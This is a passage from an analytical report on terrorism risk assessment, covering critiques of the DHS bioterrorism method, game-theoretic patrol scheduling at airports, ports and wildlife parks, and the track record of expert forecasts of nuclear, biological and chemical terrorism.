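The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the review, proposes three alternatives. One is a decision tree, which still treats events such as a failed production step as chance but assumes the terrorist picks the option with the highest expected damage at each decision. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose agent X would cause 100 expected deaths and agent Y 2,000, and experts think there is a 90% chance that terrorists would choose X. A new vaccine would cut Y's expected deaths to 50.

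| Method | Before the vaccine | After the vaccine | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree, fixed 90% and 10% | 290 | 95 | 195 |
| Decision tree, terrorist picks the worst | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |

In the decision tree, the terrorist switches to X once the vaccine exists, so further spending on Y would achieve nothing. The event tree still shows a small benefit from that spending.

In another proposal, the defender first buys defences that are too large to hide, such as a vaccine stockpile. The attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then responds with what it has bought. The model searches for the purchases that leave the attacker's best option as weak as possible. This is close to a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts. Of the three proposals, this was the only one that the committee designed mainly to divide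 a budget among defences.

The remaining alternative also uses game theory, but it allows for uncertainty about the damage from each attack. The analyst generates many random versions of the game and counts how often each decision is best. This keeps the analyst from dismissing a threat that is almost as serious as the leading one. The committee did not yet have a method for using this approach to assemble a set of defences, and did not know how long it would take to run on a realistic problem.

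The committee acknowledged that each of the three might be inadequate alone. It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as an inexpensive way to find attacks that the modellers had overlooked.

### The defence of fixed probabilities

DHS objected that the alternatives assumed terrorists were too clever. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government could not always predict the result with its models. Terrorists would act on the damage they expected, which might be quite different from the damage the government calculated. Modelling this properly would require evidence about terrorists' beliefs that nobody had. The objection has some merit, but an analyst could include mistaken beliefs in a decision tree, and the experts who guessed DHS's probabilities lacked the same evidence.

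The department also denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. Its analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. DHS said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed in a meeting that an analyst could account for an adversary's reasoning in this way. DHS also said that a simpler analysis, which scored the biological agents against several criteria, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. But the two analyses could share the same mistaken judgements because the same department did both.

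DHS was also puzzled by the committee's change of tone. It quoted the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) as calling the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had seen the full assessment only after finishing the interim report. DHS replied that it had sent copies to Parnell and another member, Gerald Brown, months earlier.

To support its case, DHS asked Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to review the literature and poll risk analysts. According to DHS, the results showed that using experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. In 2010 the two and three colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment, wrote *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism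 risk". They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineering failures.

### When the attacker knows more

Two members of the committee, Brown and Cox, disputed that last claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can do research before striking. Brown and Cox argued that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows when deciding, which the defender may not know.

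In their main example, an attacker can attempt attack A or attack B, but not both. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. Without defences, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and doesn't care how many people die.

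If the attacker learns nothing more, spending the whole budget on protecting B leaves 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget. Under the standard analysis, the defender should therefore put everything into B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then goes ahead with B. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of a successful attack on A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.

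- Without defences, expected deaths are (0.6 + 0.12) × 1 million = 720,000.
- With heavy protection at B, they are 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1 million = 180,000, so the defence saves 540,000 lives.
- With light protection at both, they are 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000, so the defence saves 576,000 lives.

Splitting the budget is now better by 36,000 lives, even though the defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct. The error was to treat B as certain to be the target. The result also depends on what the attacker can learn from research. If the attacker could learn only that B's chance was 40% or 80%, and A's 25% or 35%, B would always look better to the attacker and the standard advice would be right.

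Brown and Cox add a case in which the attacker can research both attacks and prefers A if both will work. The attacker then attacks A with probability 30%, attacks B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and gives up with probability 28%. The table applies their figures to all three cases.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns about B | Attacker learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
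| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the last case, every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker learns nothing. Brown and Cox say this case has the lowest risk to the defender because the attacker sometimes gives up, but that is true of the number of attacks, not of the expected deaths.

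### Planning for a range of probabilities

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out cannot tell which column applies, so the probability of an attack on B could be 100%, 60% or 42%. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possibilities an uncertainty set. They recommend robust optimisation, which means picking the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget to protect both targets lightly, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, whereas protecting B heavily could leave as many as 342,000.

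If the attacker in fact learns nothing, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B. A defender who could put a probability on the attacker's research might do better by using an ordinary average. If we consider only the first two columns, splitting has the lower average toll when the chance that the attacker can research B is above 62.5%. A robust planner would split the budget even if that chance were 5%. Much of the disagreement with Ezell and colleagues is therefore about whether experts can estimate such a chance well enough to rely on it.

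Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods from toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot allow for facts known only to the attacker, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They were right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the standard method goes wrong in practice. Neither side tested its method against a record of real attacks.

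The letter also cited a Pentagon crisis-forecasting project that required 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project, which found that a crude model could come close to that target by relying on whether a conflict was already under way. Such a model misses every new conflict, and the most important task of a bioterrorism assessment is to anticipate new kinds of attack.

### Estimates that change the attack

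An estimate may also influence the attacker directly. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating because, whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank as most likely will not happen.

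A risk assessment can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who is unsure what will work might trust the defender's experts and attempt the attack they rank most likely to succeed. That attack would then happen because it was ranked first, which would seem to confirm the experts' skill even if they had drawn up the list at random.

Both examples require the attacker to learn the estimate. DHS kept its ranking secret, which reduces the problem but may not remove it, because attackers can infer some of the government's priorities from a large vaccine programme or a network of detectors. The example of attacks A and B doesn't depend on a leak.

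### Averages that hide who attacked

Another example from Brown and Cox concerns the mix of attackers. The defender has records of past attacks and can improve protection against only one type. The attacker also knows which attacks were carried out by elite members and which by ordinary ones.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
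| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both elite and ordinary attackers. The combined record makes the defender look four times as vulnerable to A as to B, but only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks. If the defender strengthens protection against A and both groups switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

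Vulnerability in the three-part formula is an average over past attackers, so it can change when different people attack, even if the target stays the same. Modelling attackers of different skill levels separately would correct this. Attackers' patience can also change vulnerability. An attacker who waits for a day with a 90% chance of success will attack less often than one who settles for 50%, but will succeed more often, so threat and vulnerability have no definite values until the analyst specifies how long the attacker will wait.

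### What DHS changed

In October 2008 the department promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" (DHS, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, 2008). By then it had corrected the equation for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and attacks on agriculture to the 2008 assessment. It kept the results relative, using a revised method that Pollock had helped to develop. It also planned to explore decision models, starting in the 2009 budget year. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 version would alter the committee's findings.

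In 2006 DHS asked the health department for comments only after drafting the assessment. *National Preparedness* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes two kinds of working group added later. Experts from several agencies met at least quarterly to examine each assessment's results and drafts, and intelligence specialists met as needed to supply and check threat information. The programme had also grown to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. DHS still had no written procedure for producing the assessments. It also relied heavily on contractors, and a 2010 review by the National Academies warned that staff who outsource technical work may lose the ability to judge it.

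The assessments had limited influence on planning. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. Officials had used the assessments directly in two of 12 emergency response plans and described them as background for another seven. They had not used them for the other three, and the planners for two of those didn't know the assessments existed. GAO also examined seven programmes for detecting or responding to attacks and found that the assessments had directly informed one, the BioWatch network of detectors for airborne agents.

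GAO asked for written guidance on when officials should use the results. In 2016 DHS put that work on hold while it developed a tool to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce risk. The tool was closer to what the committee had wanted eight years earlier, because it was meant to estimate the benefit of defences rather than rank agents. Neither audit examined whether DHS had stopped treating terrorists' choices as chance events.

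### Which faults belong to the method

DHS could have fixed several of the faults without giving up event trees, by correcting the equation, reporting deaths instead of shares, merging stages that added little and documenting its calculations more fully. Other models that multiply probabilities can avoid the same faults.

However well it is built, a model that holds attack probabilities constant when defences change cannot show attackers moving to another target, as they did in Istanbul. It can also understate what a defence achieves, as in the vaccine example, where the experts had given the worst attack a low probability. Asking the experts again after each change would help, but they still would not know what the attackers had learned for themselves. The insurers' models have the same limitation when their weights stay fixed, as do estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism that multiply a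 fixed number of attempts by a chance of success.

Fixed probabilities may be good enough for estimating next year's harm if neither the defences nor the attackers' options change much. They are much less suitable for deciding where to spend a defence budget, because the spending changes the attackers' options. A new AI model can change them too, leading attackers to switch from other plans to the kind of attack it makes easier.

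## Security games that predict how attackers respond

The National Academies' committee wanted DHS to work out terrorists' choices from their aims instead of asking experts how likely each choice was. Researchers at the University of Southern California were already doing this for a much smaller problem, deciding where to send police patrols at an airport. They modelled it as a Stackelberg game, in which the police move first and the attacker watches them before choosing a target. This security game recalculates the attacker's choice whenever the defences change, unlike the insurers' models, which have fixed weights.

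### Why the defender randomises

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol, which stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding. An unstopped attack does 40 units of damage at terminal 1 and 20 at terminal 2. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and, after weeks of watching, knows how often the patrol visits each terminal but not where it will be today.

| Patrol's time at terminal 1 | Expected damage at terminal 1 | Expected damage at terminal 2 | Attacker's choice |
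|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 | Terminal 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Terminal 1 |
| 67% | 13.3 | 13.3 | Either |

Two-thirds is the best the defender can do, because any other split makes one of the terminals a better target. The patrol also has to be random. If it followed a fixed cycle of two days at terminal 1 and one day at terminal 2, the attacker would strike terminal 1 on the third day and do the full 40 units of damage.

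The attacker may not have watched the defender at all. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that surveillance takes resources and undercover officers are hard to spot. They proved that in a broad class of games, including the one for Los Angeles airport, the best schedule against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium strategy when neither side sees the other's choice. So a defender in such a game doesn't need to know how good the attacker's surveillance is. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can strike several targets at once, as the Paris attackers did in 2015.

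### A list of attacker types

Most defenders face more than one kind of attacker. A Bayesian Stackelberg game gives each type a probability and its own payoffs, and each type picks the target that suits it best. The defender looks for the schedule with the highest average reward:

Expected reward = Σ_l p_l × Σ_i x_i × R_l(i, j_l)

Here p_l is the probability that the attacker is of type l, and x_i is the probability that the defender chooses patrol i. j_l is the target that type l picks after seeing the schedule, and R_l is the defender's payoff when patrol i meets that attack. The list of types is an explicit adversary population, and the payoffs reflect how the types differ in skill, resources and aims.

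In the two-terminal example, suppose the attacker might instead be an amateur who would do only 1 unit of damage at either terminal. If the chance of facing the more dangerous attacker is above about 2.4%, the best schedule is still two-thirds at terminal 1. Below that, the patrol should divide its time equally between the terminals. But the expected damage per attack rises from 1.9 units if 10% of attackers are the dangerous kind to 12.1 if 90% are. A defender with a poor estimate of the attacker population can therefore still choose the right patrols, but a prediction of harm based on the same estimate could be wrong by a factor of six.

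ARMOR, the first security game in real use, began scheduling road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007 and dog patrols that November, according to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues. The airport police had previously rotated the checkpoints in a fixed order. They asked for ARMOR to include four types of attacker, which differ in their capabilities, their money and the constraints on their planning. The details of these types are secret, but the paper gives an illustration with a 20% chance of a well-financed, hard-core adversary and an 80% chance of an amateur.

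The payoffs depend on how much damage an attacker could do from a given road and on the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. A captured attacker may still benefit from the publicity, so the attacker's gains do not necessarily equal the defender's losses. For the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible deployments, and each type of attacker could strike one of seven terminals or do nothing. The software solved this game for all four types within 80 seconds. It used DOBSS, an algorithm that Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues developed in *Playing Games for Security* (2008) for defenders unsure which type of attacker they face. An older exact method could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

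*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the checkpoint schedule hardly changed when the share of one of two attacker types varied from 10% to 90%. The schedule was also fairly stable when the researchers quadrupled the defender's loss from a successful attack. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the one for two changed slightly. They warn, however, that other errors in the payoffs can change a game's solution a great deal.

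### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR assumes that every attacker finds the best target. People often don't, especially when several targets look about equally good. Quantal response, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. If U_i is the attacker's expected utility from target i, the chance of an attack on that target is:

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j)

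The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better target. With two targets worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, the better one receives 50% of attacks when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 5. Because λ multiplies the utilities, scoring the same targets as 20 and 10 would have the same effect as making λ ten times larger. An estimate of λ from one setting is therefore of little use in another unless both measure payoffs on comparable scales.

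The US Coast Guard was the first organisation to use quantal response in a deployed security system. Its PROTECT software has scheduled boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The game originally treated each target separately, but boat crews thought this micromanaged them, so the researchers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). A patrol starts and ends at the base and can either visit more areas or spend longer in each. Contracted risk analysts set the payoffs based on the likely casualties and economic damage. For simplicity, the Boston game treats every gain to the attacker as an equal loss to the defender.

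Nobody had a record of attacks on Boston harbour from which to estimate λ. The Coast Guard's experts ruled out purely random and perfectly rational attackers, and the researchers settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. At 4, nearly all attacks would fall on one target. The researchers planned patrols for different values of λ and chose 1.5, because those patrols did best on average against attackers across the range. This choice protects the defender when λ is unknown, but it doesn't measure how terrorists behave. Shieh and colleagues call selecting λ a complex issue for future work.

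In simulations covering a range of attacker behaviour, the λ = 1.5 schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. Its advantage grew when the simulated Coast Guard failed to carry out its patrols as planned, which happens in practice when a crew gets called away. A defender who expects perfect rationality makes several targets equally unattractive, like the two terminals in the earlier example, so a missed patrol at any of them gives the attacker a better option. The λ = 1.5 schedule usually leaves only one target at the lowest level of protection, so random errors do less damage on average.

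### Testing the models on people

The evidence for quantal response came from an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport. The player is an attacker who sees eight targets and, for each one, the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for getting caught and the probability that one of three guards is there. The player picks a target and earns or loses real money. Researchers compare methods by how well the defender does when the resulting patrol strategies face players' actual choices.

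*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, introduced quantal response to these experiments. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, by An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), reports the results. Forty players faced each strategy under seven sets of payoffs. Planning for quantal response beat planning for perfect rationality in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in five. It also beat a strategy based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge risks.

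Another approach limits how much the attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender, without trying to predict them. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues proposed a method called MATCH. It still calculates the attacker's best target, but if the attacker picks a worse one, it limits the defender's extra loss to β times what the attacker gives up. With β set to 1, the defender loses at most two extra points when the attacker gives up two by choosing badly. A very large β gives the ordinary Stackelberg solution, and a β of zero protects against the worst case regardless of what the attacker wants.

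Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 people, who played 8,823 games under 104 sets of payoffs. In the 100 sets that were new, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42, significantly worse in six and about the same in the rest. A statistical test rejected quantal response's predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then re-estimated λ separately for 15 sets of payoffs, and MATCH still did better in eight and worse in none. They had picked those 15 from the sets where MATCH had already done better, so this comparison exaggerates its advantage. But the estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to measure λ once and reuse it.

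Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, thought the fault lay in how the model scored the targets. Ordinary quantal response assumes that people calculate expected value, multiplying each payoff by its probability. The replacement, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), adds up the features that players see on the screen:

Subjective utility = w₁ × chance of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

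The penalty is a negative number, so a harsher one makes the target less attractive. From the choices of 33 players, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85 for the chance of meeting a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of meeting a guard by ten percentage points therefore deterred players as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 payoff sets from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

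The full study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The table counts only statistically significant wins and losses for the method named first.

| Comparison | Players | Wins | No clear difference | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response against perfect rationality | Paid players | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MATCH against quantal response | Online workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
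| SUQR against MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against perfect rationality | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |

SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank when the researchers built the subjective utilities into MATCH and tuned β. SUQR then won only five of the 22 payoff sets and lost three. Most of the improvement seems to have come from a better description of what people find attractive in a target, which either method can use.

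More data also improved SUQR's results. In a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards, SUQR with its old weights beat MATCH eight times and lost three times. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in that game, SUQR won 11 times and lost once. This is encouraging for defenders who can collect such data, but less so for those who would have to borrow weights from elsewhere.

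### Whether the players resemble terrorists

Online workers playing for small bonuses may choose very differently from people planning an attack. Taylor and colleagues concede that laboratory players necessarily come from a different population from attackers. A committed group has months to plan and may care about symbolism or revenge, neither of which appears in the game.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to answer this by recruiting 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Still using the online workers' weights, SUQR did better against the experts than planning for perfect rationality did in all 22 payoff sets. Its advantage over MATCH was much smaller than before. The experiment shows that people with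 professional knowledge of security still make the mistakes these models rely on. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the experts saw the same payoffs on the same screen, whereas a real defender has to guess what an attacker values.

MATCH needs no data on how attackers make mistakes, but it does need their payoffs, which are just as hard to obtain. None of the methods in these experiments accounts for attackers who know something the defender doesn't about which attack will work, as in Brown and Cox's example.

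### Ports without attacks and parks full of snares

Successful protection at a port or an airport leaves almost nothing to measure. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would give a fair comparison, but Taylor and colleagues describe this as impractical at best and unethical at worst. They list seven stops in January 2009 at which police found firearms, including one car with 16 handguns. Those drivers may not have planned to attack the airport, and without figures for earlier checkpoints, nobody can tell whether police found more guns using ARMOR than they would have with the old rota.

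The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after PROTECT. The old schedule had a regular lull on one day of the week and a peak on another, and crews sometimes visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Under PROTECT the lull disappeared and the valuable targets got consistently more visits. The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess the port from a terrorist's point of view. An and colleagues report that the team found deterrence had improved, but the published account gives no figures. That team had also advised the boat crews on how to patrol, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the software alone.

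A complaint from the Coast Guard shows why people need help to be unpredictable. A user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. over 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. But if 60 patrols each start at a random hour, about two of the 24 hours will go unused on average.

Wildlife parks have a much better record of attacks. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) explains that both organised poachers and local villagers use snares, because a snare can cost just $0.50 to $2 and takes little skill to set. Rangers record the snares they find, which gives researchers many attacks to learn from. The records are incomplete, because patrols find only a small part of the poaching and there are no human victims to report the rest.

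*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes field tests of a prediction system called PAWS in Uganda and Cambodia. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, the researchers selected 2-by-2-kilometre blocks and sorted them into low, medium and high predicted risk, without telling the rangers which were which. In both periods of the test, the rangers on average found the most poaching in the high-risk blocks and the least in the low-risk ones. However, they also put more effort into the high-risk blocks than into the low-risk ones, and extra searching tends to turn up more snares, so part of the difference may reflect the extra effort. Even so, the test checked PAWS's predictions against real offenders, which has not been done for ARMOR or PROTECT.

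Predicting where poachers will strike under current patrols is easier than predicting what they will do when the patrols change. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, set out to explain why models that predicted attacks accurately had sometimes led to poor patrol plans. They showed that the data must include attackers' responses to many different patrol strategies, and that a large number of attacks cannot make up for a lack of such variety. If rangers have always guarded the waterhole and ignored the northern boundary, even ten years of records will not show where poachers would go if the rangers moved north.

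Sinha and colleagues also found that a more flexible model predicted poaching better than SUQR on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The flexible model assumes little more than that a small change in patrols will not cause a sudden jump in poachers' behaviour, but it needs more data than SUQR. Few defenders outside wildlife protection and ordinary crime could supply enough.

### A good defence against an assumed attack

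Security games produce a patrol schedule, usually on the assumption that somebody will attack. In Korzhyk and colleagues' standard definition, the attacker can only choose which target to attack. The type probabilities in a Bayesian game add up to one, so they describe the mix of attackers but not how many there are or how often they try. The games can help estimate the chance of success and the harm per success in the formula for expected harm, but the numbers of actors and attempts have to come from other sources.

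Quantal response has the same limitation, even though it produces probabilities of attack, because only the differences between utilities affect the result. If better security lowers two targets' value to the attacker from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, the model with λ = 1 still predicts that 73% of attacks will go to the better target, and the total number of attacks stays the same. An AI system that made every target easier to attack by the same amount would not change the model's prediction either.

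Adding the option of staying at home fixes part of this. If staying at home is worth 0, the attacker in that example chooses it 9% of the time before security improves and 21% of the time afterwards. ARMOR includes such an option, and in one of its tests the weaker type of attacker gave up once there were two checkpoints. But the modeller has to decide what staying at home is worth to each type, and records of attacks contain no information about people who never tried.

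An attacker who gives up on one target may also switch to one that the game doesn't include, as happened in Istanbul. If an attacker switched away from Los Angeles airport in this way, Taylor and colleagues would count it as a success for ARMOR. That is reasonable for the airport police but not for an estimate of total harm.

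## Expert forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism and their record

Security games don't estimate the number of attacks, so that figure has to come from elsewhere. A common method is to ask experts how likely an attack is within a fixed period. Several people and panels made such forecasts in the years after September 2001 about nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism, and the periods they covered have now ended.

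### The Lugar survey

Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, ran the best-known survey. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that he sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. Respondents included former defence secretaries, weapons scientists and scholars, but nobody then serving in the administration. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued and did not present the result as a scientific poll. The group may have leaned towards high estimates, since 66 of 84 respondents thought their own country spent too little on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and none thought it spent too much.

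Lugar asked for the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The nuclear question covered any attack "involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", including one by a government. The other three covered only attacks by terrorists. A biological or chemical attack had to be "major" and cause "numerous fatalities". A radiological attack, using a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material, had to affect a major portion of a city.

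| Attack | 5 years, average | 5 years, median | 10 years, average | 10 years, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely a nuclear attack was within ten years, one answered zero and four answered 100%. Those four answers raised the average from about 25% to 29%, which is one reason to prefer the median.

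Lugar also put the chance of at least one of the four attacks at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten. He warned against simply combining the percentages, because the risks were not independent. Combining the median estimates as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, close to his figures. If the attacks tended to occur together, the ten-year figure could be as low as 40%.

Later writers sometimes misreported which event the 70% referred to. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory's catalogue of uses of the survey, lists an article from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, whose headline put the chance of a nuclear terrorist act at 70%. The survey contains no probability for nuclear terrorism alone. Of its respondents, 79% thought a nuclear attack was more likely to come from terrorists than from a government, but that is a share of people, so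 multiplying it by 29% would not give the probability of nuclear terrorism.

By 2015 terrorists had not carried out a nuclear attack, a major biological attack or a dirty bomb attack in a city. Chemical attacks are harder to judge. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state.

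Lugar's survey also asked how many countries would acquire their first nuclear weapon. For the next ten years, the median answer was four, and 69 of 77 respondents expected at least two. For the next 20 years, the median was six, and 60 of 63 expected at least two. Only North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006, was added in either period, so almost all the respondents guessed too high on a question with a clear answer. Their errors probably had common causes, so they aren't independent evidence, and people can misjudge governments without misjudging terrorists. Even so, these answers are stronger evidence of a tendency to overestimate than the absence of attacks is.

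### A commission's forecast for 2013

In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that the commission had written more than 100 pages without explaining how it reached this probability, beyond saying that it had talked to many experts.

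The forecast was also hard to prove wrong. It applied only "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", so the commission could credit five years without an attack to government action. It also depended on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) pointed out before the deadline that a bomb laced with chlorine might qualify. American courts had already convicted a man in Illinois of attempting to use weapons of mass destruction after he bought fake hand grenades from an informant. If the term means a weapon that kills very large numbers of people, as it ordinarily does, the predicted attack did not happen.

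### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an attack within ten years and another gives 50%. If no attack occurs in that time, the odds shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). Someone who initially found the two equally credible should then put 66% probability on the first being right. An attack would instead shift the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of 10 (50% divided by 5%).

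The same calculation works for other pairs of forecasts.

| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Shift towards the lower after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a decade | 50% a decade | 1.9 to 1 |
| 5% a decade | 20% a decade (Lugar's nuclear median) | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% a year | 20% a year | 8.4 to 1 |

Years without an attack are useful evidence against very high forecasts. Mueller quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If that were right, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of no such explosion in the 19 years since. But distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, even with odds of just 10 to 1, would take about 250 years without an explosion, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

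Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who answered Lugar's survey and sat on the 2008 commission, judged in 2004 that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) accepts that he lost the bets but defends his forecast by comparing the result to one toss of a slightly weighted coin. He also gives odds of at least 51% for an attack by the end of 2024.

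Allison was right that one decade without an attack could not refute his forecast. A second has now passed without one, and on his figures the chance of two such decades was 24%. This record favours a rival forecast of 5% per decade over his by about 3.8 to 1. Allison also concedes that he may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and says it hardly matters whether the odds are 51% or 15%, because the consequences would be terrible and prevention is cheap. That argument may be enough to justify locking up uranium, but it is not enough for an estimate of expected harm, which differs by a factor of more than three between those odds.

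### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Two estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism include their calculations, and they differ enormously. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes that only two groups have some chance of success and that each has a 30% chance of trying to acquire a bomb or the material for one in a given year, which gives an expected 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can take one of four routes.

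| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The total chance of getting the material is 20%. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6% of attempts end in an explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year risk is 29%. If an explosion does $4 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade.

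Bunn's 29% matches the average in Lugar's survey, but Bunn says the match is a coincidence, and Lugar's figure includes attacks by governments. Bunn presents his inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to try others. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of building a working bomb cuts the ten-year risk to 8%.

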